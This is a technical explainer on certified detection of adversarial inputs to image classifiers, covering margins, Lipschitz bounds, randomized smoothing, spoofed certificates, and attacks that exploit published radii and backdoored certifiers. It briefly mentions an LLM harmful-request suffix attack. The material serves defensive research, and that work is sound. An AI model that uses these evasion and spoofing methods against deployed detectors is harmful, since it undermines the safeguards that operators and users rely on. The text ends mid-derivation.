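# Certifying detection metrics that separate adversarial from benign inputs

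## Detectors, thresholds and certificates

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that the model's output is wrong. A benign input, also called clean, is one that nobody has altered to mislead the model. A detection metric is a number, computed for each input, that is designed to differ between adversarial and benign inputs. The system refuses inputs whose number lies on the wrong side of a threshold. Certifying a detection metric means proving something about every input in a stated set, for instance that no attack below a given size gets past the threshold. Most of the mathematics comes from work on certified robustness, where researchers prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer.

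### Adversarial examples and the budget

The best-known adversarial example began as a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. For each number in the image they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then they moved every number by 0.007 in the harmful direction. GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. In symbols, the change is

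η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the error that training minimises, and ε the 0.007. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file.

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial inputs with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the score by ε·m·n. This total grows with n, which is large for an image, even though each value shifts by only ε. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its effects mostly cancel.

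The problem persists in much larger systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports an altered panda image that commercial vision-language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog.

Calling a change "small" requires a norm, which measures the change's size. The l∞ norm is the largest shift in any single value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, or the straight-line distance. If an image has 150,000 values and each moves by 0.01, the change has an l∞ norm of 0.01 but an l2 norm of about 3.9. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 (the full range of an 8-bit value), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

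The budget ε is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that a guarantee covers. The defender chooses it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who exceeds the budget, for example by rotating the image, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a budget quoted without its norm.

### The parts of a detector

A detector consists of a detection metric, a threshold and a rule for handling refused inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The classifier is unchanged. If the detector accepts an input, the system returns the classifier's answer. If not, the system returns no label and does not try to recover the original image. A content platform sends a refused upload to a human reviewer, an access gate runs a second identity check when a face is refused,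 and a self-driving car makes a safe stop when a camera frame is refused.

A detector can use almost any metric. ContraNet, one of the detectors in the comparison, reconstructs the image with a second network and measures the reconstruction error, so large values are suspicious. Another, A²D, measures how hard it is to change the classifier's answer by perturbing the input. Its small values are suspicious, because an input that an attacker has moved across a class boundary usually lies close to that boundary.

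Two rates describe how a detector performs in a test. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that the detector refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it refuses. Zhang and his co-authors count only successful adversarial examples in the TPR, meaning those that change the classifier's answer. They compared a detector of their own with A²D on an ImageNet classifier called ViT-B/16, at an l2 budget of 0.1. Scaled to 1,000 inputs of each kind, their rates give these counts:

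| Detector | Adversarial, refused | Adversarial, accepted | Benign, refused | Benign, accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based detector | 1,000 | 0 | 36 | 964 | 100% | 3.6% |
| A²D | 895 | 105 | 112 | 888 | 89.5% | 11.2% |

Neither rate means much without the other. A detector that refuses everything has a TPR of 100%, and an FPR of 100% as well.

### Why refuse inputs instead of classifying them correctly

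The obvious alternative to a detector is a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly. Such classifiers exist, but they are less accurate on clean inputs. In 2019 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, an ImageNet classifier hardened against small changes got 67% of clean images right, and a version hardened against larger ones got only 44%. *LipNeXt* (2026) still names poor performance on large datasets such as ImageNet as the main criticism of the other main approach, networks whose architecture limits their sensitivity, and tries to answer it with bigger models. An operator who has already deployed a model may also be unable to retrain it. A detector does not change that model or its answers on accepted inputs, but it refuses some benign inputs, and the operator needs staff or fallback systems to handle them.

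In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace research on adversarial inputs to Biggio and colleagues, who evaded support vector machines and neural networks with altered inputs, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Most early defences tried to classify the altered inputs correctly, and most failed, so researchers turned to detection, assuming that adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural images. Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They concluded that detection was much harder than people had believed, and found that many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

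*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification, by showing how to turn a good detector into a good classifier. A detector is robust at a clean input x if the system accepts x and labels it correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Given an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x, the new classifier uses the system's label if the detector accepts x̂. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed because x itself is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct.

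The construction is useless in practice because the search is intractable for a deep network, but it can test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. He argues that such a classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were slow, because nobody knows how to increase robustness with extra computation; the evidence suggests that data is the limit, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

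His definition counts refusing a clean input as an error, so a detector with a high FPR implies only a weak classifier and raises no suspicion. A claim that a detector refuses nearly all attacks at a large budget and hardly any benign inputs should raise suspicion.

### Margin, Lipschitz constant and certified radius

A classifier assigns a score to each class and answers with the highest. The margin is the model's score for its top class minus its score for the runner-up:

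margin(x) = F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x)

where F_j(x) is the score of class j and y is the top class. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in the model's output to change in its input, so that for any two inputs

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Together they limit what an attacker can do. To change the answer, the attacker has to close the margin. The shortest way, measured in the l2 norm, is to lower the top score by half the margin and raise the runner-up by the other half, which moves the vector of scores a distance of margin/√2. A change of size ‖δ‖ in the input moves that vector by at most L·‖δ‖. The answer therefore cannot change within

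radius = margin / (√2 · L).

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the predicted class provably does not change. For the l2 norm, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a radius of margin / (√2 · L) and used it to train networks with larger radii. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, and L is the network's Lipschitz constant in the chosen norm. If the top two scores are 4.0 and 1.2 and L is 2, the margin is 2.8 and the radius is about 0.99. For a general lp norm, Brau and colleagues give the radius as margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For l∞ the divisor is 2L.

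Computing the margin takes one run of the model, but computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, meaning that no known method stays feasible as networks grow. The usual substitute is to bound the constant of each layer and multiply the bounds. The product is always a valid upper bound on L, but it is often far too large. In one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their upper bound was about 40 times the true constant, which shrinks every certified radius by the same factor. Designers can avoid this problem by giving each layer a constant of 1, so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1, but this requires building and training a special network.

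*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a radius. A radius is sound if no input within it gets a different class, and complete if some input just beyond it does. For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ is both. The margin formula with a loose L is sound but not complete, so attacks may fail well beyond the radius. A small radius therefore does not prove that an input is fragile, let alone that someone has tampered with it.

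### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the need for L. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and answers with the majority class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the top class and p_B the same for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the majority answer stays the same within an l2 radius of

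R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice they put p_B at its worst case, 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give the top class probability p_A at x, which is the one whose probability for that class falls most when the attacker shifts the input by δ. This classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the shift. After the shift, it still gives the top class a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof does not depend on how the original classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

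Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a lower bound from samples, and the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Prediction without a radius takes much less computation, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. On clean ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. The radius applies only to the majority vote, not to the original classifier run once on the image without added noise.

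### Measured and proved detection

A measured TPR covers the attacks that somebody ran. The 100% in the table above comes from one of them, the basic iterative method, which repeats small gradient steps inside the budget. A different attack might do better, and no amount of testing rules that out. A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whatever attack produced it. Zhang and colleagues call a detector certified at budget ε if, for every clean input x and every altered input within ε of x that changes the classifier's answer, the detector refuses the altered input. (Other guarantees are possible, including ones that limit the refusal of benign inputs.)

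Observed and guaranteed detection can differ within a single experiment. On ViT-B/16, the proof covered 63% of the adversarial examples that the margin-based detector refused. This share is the cert%, the fraction of all successful in-budget adversarial examples in a test that are both refused and covered by the proof. The detector also refused the other 37%, but the proof does not guarantee those refusals. Checking whether the proof covers an adversarial example requires the clean original, which the tester has but the operator of a deployed system does not, so the operator cannot tell which refusals are covered. Cert% is also a test result, and a different attack could produce a different share. The guarantee is independent of the test only if the proof covers every possible attack within the budget.

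A certified radius guarantees that a model's answer stays the same near an input, but it does not certify detection. If the model is confidently wrong about an input, the radius shows only that it stays wrong nearby, as Brau and his co-authors point out. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an adversarial example can have a certified radius of its own, so having a radius does not indicate whether an input has been attacked. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer, with the same confidence, to every input. It certifies all of them and is useless. Adversarial examples may well have smaller radii on average, since they tend to lie near class boundaries, but Cullen's group regards this as a rule of thumb without theoretical backing. Using a radius to prove something about refusals requires a further argument that involves both the budget and the threshold.

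A correct proof can still fail in software because it assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Jin and colleagues searched just inside the computed radius for altered inputs that changed the answer. In theory, no such inputs exist. But when they measured the size of the change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they found them in more than half of their trials with random linear classifiers and in up to 15% with a neural network for handwritten digits. Subtracting a small safety allowance from the radius does not reliably help, since the error grows with the size of the input and the number of operations. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every step.

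## Deciding what the certificate should guarantee

The builder of a detector first has to choose what to prove. A detector can fail by accepting an adversarial example or by refusing a benign input, and most certificates rule out only one of these errors. In the table of possible guarantees below, c(x) is the class the classifier gives x, and x̂ is an altered version of x. D(x) is 1 if the detector refuses x and 0 if it accepts x.

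| Guarantee | Statement | Errors that remain possible | Suitable deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-side certificate | For every benign x and every x̂ within ε of x, if c(x̂) ≠ c(x) then D(x̂) = 1 | Refusals of benign inputs, at any rate | A missed attack costs far more than a refusal, as in a car that can stop safely |
| Specificity-side certificate | For every benign x in a stated set, D(x) = 0 | Missed attacks, at any rate | A refusal has serious consequences for the user, such as a locked account |
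| Statistical bound on the FPR | With confidence 1 − α, a randomly drawn benign x has D(x) = 1 with probability at most φ | Missed attacks, at any rate, and refusals of a share φ of benign inputs | A steady stream of inputs goes to a fixed number of reviewers |
| Joint bound | For at least a share 1 − β of benign x with correct label y: c(x) = y, D(x) = 0, and every x̂ within ε has c(x̂) = y or D(x̂) = 1 | Any error on the remaining share β | Both errors are costly, as at an access gate with many legitimate users |

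### Guarantees against missed attacks

Zhang and colleagues define a certified detector by the recall-side statement. As written, this definition covers changes in the predicted class, which are not always errors. Suppose a classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a wolf as a husky, and a small alteration changes its answer to "wolf". The detector must reject the altered photograph, although its label is now right, and may accept the original, whose label is wrong.

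The words "for every benign x" also need checking. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines certified detection one image at a time. The attacker places a patch on the image, like a sticker on a stop sign, and can change every pixel under it. For each benign image, the method determines whether the detector will warn about every patched version that is classified differently from the original. The main result is the share of test images with this guarantee. An attacker who starts from any other image may evade detection.

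"Certified defence" has several meanings as well. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) find the term used for a training method, for the percentage of test points on which a model is provably stable and correct, and for a run-time check that withholds the model's answer when the proof fails. Only the run-time check gives a decision about the current input.

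A budget can be too large as well as too small. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who appends words to a harmful request, a setting in which some defences can certify very large radii. A request for bomb-making instructions arguably becomes harmless if the added words are "Do not answer this". A certificate that covers every suffix of that length therefore requires the system to treat a benign prompt as an attack.

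### Guarantees against needless refusals

Zhang and colleagues place CTT, an earlier detector by Shumailov and colleagues, on the specificity side. They describe its guarantee in two ways: every input that CTT flags is adversarial, and CTT flags no clean input. If an attacker alters an input without changing the classifier's answer, that input is no longer clean, but by their definition it isn't adversarial either. Flagging it would violate the guarantee under the first description but not the second. A service that locks accounts when an input is flagged would need to know which description holds.

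A proof about every benign input also requires a mathematical description of the benign inputs, and nobody has one for natural photographs. The builder can restrict the proof to a stated set or settle for a statistical bound estimated from a sample, which holds only while the inputs in use resemble that sample. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) argue in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that robustness figures from before deployment likewise lose their meaning if the inputs shift, and that an attacker can cause the shift.

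Lorenz and his co-authors mainly study an attacker who wants the system to refuse inputs. Neither a recall-side certificate nor a limit on the FPR covers this threat, because the refused inputs are not benign and need not change class. In the systems they study, a certifier checks each prediction at run time, and if the proof fails, the system abstains and hands the input to a fallback, such as a human operator. The attacker plants a backdoor during training, either by supplying the finished model or by adding examples to the training data. The model behaves normally in evaluation, but a trigger in the input makes the proof fail. With 1% poisoned data, the share of inputs with a certified prediction fell by up to 95 percentage points. They also adapted existing backdoor defences to the attack, with little or no effect. The certifier issued no false certificates, but the attack shifted work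 to the fallback, which is serious if the fallback is to stop a car on a motorway.

For patches, Zhou and colleagues offer a guarantee that does exclude warnings provoked by an attacker. They call a benign image x certifiably unwavering if every patched version x′ gets the same label, c(x′) = c(x), and raises no warning, D(x′) = 0. The patched versions include x itself, so the guarantee also excludes a warning about the original image. They suggest using it in automated passport control, where a traveller with a partly covered or injured face should still match a certified photograph. At best, their system certified 44.68% of test images as unwavering on ImageNet, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 and 78.75% on CIFAR-10.

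### The detector that refuses everything

A certificate should cover both kinds of error, because a useless detector can satisfy a guarantee about either one alone. A detector with D(x) = 1 for every x satisfies the recall-side definition at every budget, although its FPR is 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and always report the TPR and FPR together. A detector that accepts every input satisfies the specificity-side statement and any bound on the FPR, but it detects no attacks.

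Working detectors can come close to the useless case of refusing every input. On an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, at an l2 budget of 0.5, one of Zhang's detectors refused 93.6% of clean images. Training the classifier on attacked images reduced this to 32.2%, with a TPR of at least 99%, but the TPR alone would not have shown the improvement.

One remedy is to demand two statements, a recall-side certificate and a statistical limit on the FPR. Another is to prove a single joint statement, and Tramèr's definition of a robust detector supplies one. Let f be the whole system, classifier and detector together, and let ⊥ stand for a refusal. The robust risk with detection at distance ε is

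R = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 benign images, a system mislabels 40, refuses another 60, and for a further 100 accepts some altered version under a wrong label. Its risk is 20%. The detector that refuses everything has a risk of 100%. The single figure does not show how the failures divide, so an operator who has to staff a review desk still needs the FPR.

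Joint statements that leave out the correct label are easier to prove but allow more failures. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues describe one called global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless the system refuses at least one of them. A system can meet this condition by refusing a benign image and accepting an altered version of it under a wrong class, or by refusing everything. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) similarly aims for the prediction to stay the same on altered inputs within a radius, or for the defence to decline to certify it. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would meet both conditions.

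Tramèr shows roughly how demanding the joint guarantee is with a converse to his reduction from detection to classification. If a classifier has robust risk β at ε/2, then a detector built from it has joint risk at most β at ε, provided the detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. If this detector accepts an altered input x̂ at distance ε from x, the classifier assigns the same class to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so if the classifier is robust at x, that class is correct.

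The detector loses clean accuracy because it answers correctly only on benign inputs where the classifier is robust. The CIFAR-10 classifier with about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector with the same joint success rate at 8/255, and the system would refuse or mislabel up to 21% of benign images. Both percentages rest on measured robustness, which has not been proved.

### What a certified radius proves about an input

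The calculation of a certified radius at an input z does not use z's correct label or its history, so the certificate describes the prediction at z and cannot show whether an attacker manipulated z. People often mistake a certificate about a prediction for one about the input. Lorenz and colleagues do so in passing when they write that a run-time certificate "can guarantee that the input was not manipulated by an attacker".

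Cullen and colleagues call the resulting problem "detection without distinction". A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class, though researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description does little harm on a test set, where the researcher knows the labels and can set aside the images that the model gets wrong, but a deployed system has no labels. If z is benign and correctly classified, the nearest change of class may be an adversarial example or a genuine boundary, such as the one between cats and dogs. If z is itself adversarial, the nearest change of class may restore the correct class or produce another wrong one.

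They conclude in Theorem 1 that the existence of a certificate doesn't indicate whether an input has been attacked, since the certified class may be correct or incorrect. In their example of a constant classifier, the single class has an expectation of 0.75, meaning that 75% of the noisy copies of any input are assigned to it. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, every input then has a certified radius of 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. With ten equally common classes, the classifier is right 10% of the time. Its radius is useless as a detection metric because any threshold rejects either all inputs or none.

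The constant classifier example supports only the part of the theorem that says a certificate does not imply a correct answer. It cannot show a successful attack receiving a certificate, because no attack can change a constant classifier's answer. A classifier on the number line that answers A for every number below 0 and B for every number above 0 can show this. A benign input at −0.3 has class A and a radius of 0.3. An attacker who shifts it by 0.5 reaches 0.2, where the class is B and the radius is 0.2. An attacker who shifts it by 2 reaches 1.7, where the class is B and the radius is 1.7, much larger than the benign input's radius.

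The conclusion changes if the attacker can shift an input by only a limited amount. If that limit is 0.5, an input with a certified radius of 1.7 cannot be a successful adversarial example, because everything within 0.5 of it, including the original, has the same class. Tramèr relies on this when he notes that certification always fails on an adversarial example within the budget, so a detector can reject inputs with small radii. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified distance cannot change the class, but they reply that the prediction may have been wrong from the start and that someone may have altered the input without success. Both points are correct, but "no information" is too strong once the budget is known. The real weakness is that a certificate cannot show that the attacker kept to the budget.

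### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker ignores the budget. They searched for altered images that a certified classifier would mislabel and also certify with a large radius. The changes were large in norm but smooth, mostly a gentle lightening and darkening, so the pictures still looked natural. A smoothed ImageNet classifier took one altered black swan for a hook. For several noise levels σ, they compared the mean certified l2 radius of natural images with that of attacked ones:

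| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii than the unattacked ones at every noise level. Ghiasi and his co-authors claim this holds in general, but on ImageNet the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

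Given these figures, refusing inputs with small radii is a poor defense for anyone who cannot rely on the budget. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the radii of natural and attacked images have almost the same mean and the same standard deviation, 0.109. If the radii were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.30 would refuse half the natural images and about 46% of the attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a threshold at the natural mean would refuse half the natural images and only about 10% of the attacked ones.

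The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 models trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies l∞ robustness by passing bounds on the values through each layer. At a budget of 2/255, nine small models gave, on average, a wrong label with a certificate to 46% of attacked images and a correct label with a certificate to 42% of natural images. At 8/255, the shares were 33% and 28%. These percentages follow from the paper's table of error rates, although the success rate given in its text for 2/255 is roughly 15%.

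Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the spoofed certificates are all technically correct. Each one guarantees that the class stays the same within its radius, and the original image lies outside that radius. Spoofing is limited because the certified regions around the original and attacked images have different classes and so cannot overlap. The two radii therefore add up to no more than the size of the change, and an attacker who wants a large certificate has to make a large change.

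False certificates are a different problem, caused by faulty software. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier that declared an output robust at any budget whenever all its class scores were equal, even though tied scores have a margin of zero and nothing can be certified. They confirmed that an attacker with access to the model could find inputs that triggered the error on three standard image sets. Correcting the program removes this error but would not stop the spoofed certificates.

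### Certificates as information for attackers

A published radius is also useful to an attacker. It marks out a region around the original where searching is pointless. Once the attacker has found an adversarial example, the radius at that example shows how much closer to the original it can move and still keep its wrong class. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea and compared it with four standard ones. They tested the attacks on smoothed classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. They aimed for adversarial examples that had certificates of their own, since an input with a radius of zero would probably attract attention.

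On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the informed attack succeeded on 91% of images and made the smallest change of any attack on 87%. Its median l2 change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack. On MNIST at the same noise level, the medians were 2.02 for the informed attack and 2.17 for PGD. The gap looked much wider on ImageNet, at 1.14 for the informed attack and 2.05 for PGD, but there the informed attack succeeded on only 63% of images and PGD on 82%. The medians include only successful attacks, so the informed attack's median may be lower partly because it failed on the harder images. The informed attack took about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 51 for PGD.

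No individual certificate failed in these tests, since every adversarial example lay outside the certified radius of its original. The attacker instead succeeded with smaller changes, which are harder for people to notice. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep both certificates and class probabilities confidential, because anyone who knows the probabilities and σ can recompute the radius. Their attack beat the others even with only an estimate of σ. They recommend releasing only the predicted class but leave open how well this works, since a determined attacker could train a substitute model. A detector has to reveal slightly more than the class, because each refusal shows the attacker which side of the threshold the input fell on.

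A recall-side certificate limits the threat from smaller changes because it covers every change within the budget, however the attacker found it. If an attacker shrinks a change until it fits within the budget, the detector must refuse it. Secrecy matters more when a proof covers only some of a detector's refusals.

### Whether certificates still help

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues consider two replies to these criticisms. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree that any improvement from a certificate is real, but they still expect "security theatre", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. If vendors sell certificates as proof of resilience, operators may drop other safeguards and stop improving their models. The second reply is that certification is still research for technical users, who are not so easily misled. They answer that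 technical users also need to know the limits, and that managers and customers will eventually rely on these systems without following the details. All this is a prediction about how people behave, and the paper offers no measurements of operators who became careless after buying a certified model.

Mangal and colleagues had argued two years earlier that certification is worth pursuing, mainly because it ends the cycle in which each new defence works only until someone invents a stronger attack. They admit that few practitioners use it and that its practical effect is unclear. They also accept that real attackers need not stay within a norm bound, but treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement because a model that fails under tiny alterations is unlikely to withstand less restricted ones.

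The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about how buyers will interpret it. Ghiasi's results are evidence against treating a large radius as a sign that an input is safe, but they don't undermine Mangal's argument, because no one had claimed a guarantee for changes that large. Cullen and colleagues go further and say that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. A detector that rejects inputs without a sufficient radius uses this information, and whether it is usable depends on how many benign inputs also lack one.

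## Certifying a threshold from the classifier's margin

A small perturbation can push an input across a class boundary, but not far past it. A successful adversarial example therefore has a small margin in its new class, and a detector can catch all such examples by rejecting inputs with small margins. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on that margin. Their proof uses only one fact about the network, an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant.

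### The inequality

Let x be a benign input with class a, and let x̂ = x + δ be an altered version with a different class b. The margin of x is the lead of class a over its closest rival, so it cannot exceed the lead of a over b:

margin(x) ≤ F_a(x) − F_b(x).

At x̂ the two classes swap roles:

margin(x̂) ≤ F_b(x̂) − F_a(x̂).

Adding the two lines and grouping the terms by class gives

margin(x) + margin(x̂) ≤ [F_a(x) − F_a(x̂)] + [F_b(x̂) − F_b(x)].

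Write u for the first bracket, the fall in the score of a, and v for the second, the rise in the score of b. Since (u − v)² cannot be negative, u + v ≤ √2 · √(u² + v²). The quantity √(u² + v²) is the l2 length of the change in these two scores. It cannot exceed the length of the change in the whole vector of scores, which is at most L · ‖δ‖. Hence

margin(x) + margin(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

Zhang and colleagues state this as Lemma IV.1, with margin(x) moved to the right-hand side. They prove it for any lp norm, replacing √2 with the constant in that norm's certified radius (2 for l∞).

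### The threshold

The operator of a deployed detector sees x̂ but not x, and so cannot compute margin(x). But no margin is negative, because the top score is at least as high as every other score. Dropping margin(x) from the left-hand side leaves margin(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖, and the budget limits ‖δ‖ to ε. The detector can therefore use the rule

refuse z if margin(z) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

Every successful adversarial example within the budget satisfies this condition, so the rule meets the recall-side definition even when the attacker knows L, ε and the rule.

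Zhang and colleagues write the test with "<" and justify it by margin(x) ≥ 0, but this lets through some adversarial inputs whose margin exactly equals the threshold. Suppose an input is a single number t, with scores of −t/√2 for class A and t/√2 for class B, so that L = 1. At t = 0 the scores tie, and suppose the software outputs A. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can move the input to t = 0.5, where the class is B and the margin is √2 · L · ε, or about 0.707. The strict test accepts this input. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues assume margin(x) > 0, which makes "<" sufficient. Refusing on equality makes that assumption unnecessary, and the only drawback is that it also refuses benign inputs exactly on the threshold.

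L must bound the classifier's sensitivity everywhere, or the proof fails. An overestimate keeps the proof valid but raises the threshold in proportion. A bound 40 times the true constant, like the one Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated, would raise a threshold of 0.707 to about 28. Detectors for ordinary networks therefore often estimate L near each input and give up part of the guarantee.

Dividing both sides of the rule by √2 · L turns the left-hand side into margin(z) / (√2 · L), the certified radius of z, so the detector refuses z exactly when that radius is at most ε. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had already built a classifier that abstains in this way in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their network has an extra score for refusal. If j is the top class, the refusal score is the largest value of F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε among the other classes i, where K_i is an upper bound on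 the Lipschitz constant of the score of class i alone. The network answers only if F_j(x) is strictly higher than the refusal score. When it does answer, j remains the top class within a distance of ε, because F_j can fall by at most K_j · ε and each F_i can rise by at most K_i · ε.

The detection guarantee then follows because, as noted earlier, an input with a certified radius above ε cannot result from a successful attack within ε.

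Some versions of the rule use √2 · L and others use K_i + K_j, and either constant can be larger, depending on the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a check with a separate constant for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the gap between their scores can change. The exact constant for a pair is never larger than √2 · L or K_i + K_j, so computing a tight bound on it gives fewer refusals with the same guarantee.

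### A worked example

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is √2 · 1 · 0.5, or 0.707. The table applies the rule to three benign inputs. The last column gives the largest margin an adversarial version within the budget could have, which is 0.707 minus the clean margin.

| Clean margin | Certified radius | Decision on the clean input | Largest margin after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.707 | Accept | No attack within the budget succeeds |
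| 0.6 | 0.424 | Refuse | 0.107 |
| 0.3 | 0.212 | Refuse | 0.407 |

An attacker must alter the input with margin 1.0 by at least 0.707 to change its class, which exceeds the budget. The input with margin 0.6 is a false positive. The attacker can reach the largest margin in a new class from the input with margin 0.3, because reaching the boundary uses less of the budget. Even then, the altered input has a margin of at most 0.407, so the detector refuses it.

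The detector would also have refused that input before the attack. In general, if an attack within the budget can succeed against a benign input, the input's certified radius is at most ε, so the detector refuses it even unaltered. The rule refuses the whole region near the boundary, including the adversarial examples, and so does not distinguish attacked inputs from vulnerable ones.

A builder can halve the threshold to 0.354 by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which the detector only has to refuse attacks on benign inputs that it would itself accept. Such an input has a margin above 0.354, so its adversarial versions have margins below 0.707 − 0.354, or 0.354 after rounding, and the detector refuses them. The detector now accepts the input with margin 0.6. It still refuses the one with margin 0.3, but an attacker could change that input so that a wrong class has a margin of 0.407, which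 the detector would accept. The full recall-side definition therefore no longer holds. This would matter at an access gate, because the attacker may well start from a photograph that the gate would have refused.

The weaker guarantee corresponds to the global robustness that Cullen and colleagues describe, in which a band of width ε separates the accepted regions of different classes. With the full threshold, the band is 2ε wide, because the margins of two accepted inputs from different classes sum to more than 2 · √2 · L · ε. Tramèr's construction has the same factor of two.

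### Adversarial examples with certificates

The rule accepts any of the spoofed images of Ghiasi and colleagues whose certified radius exceeds ε. This does not contradict the proof. Dividing the inequality by √2 · L gives the limit on spoofed certificates described earlier,

radius(x) + radius(x̂) ≤ ‖δ‖,

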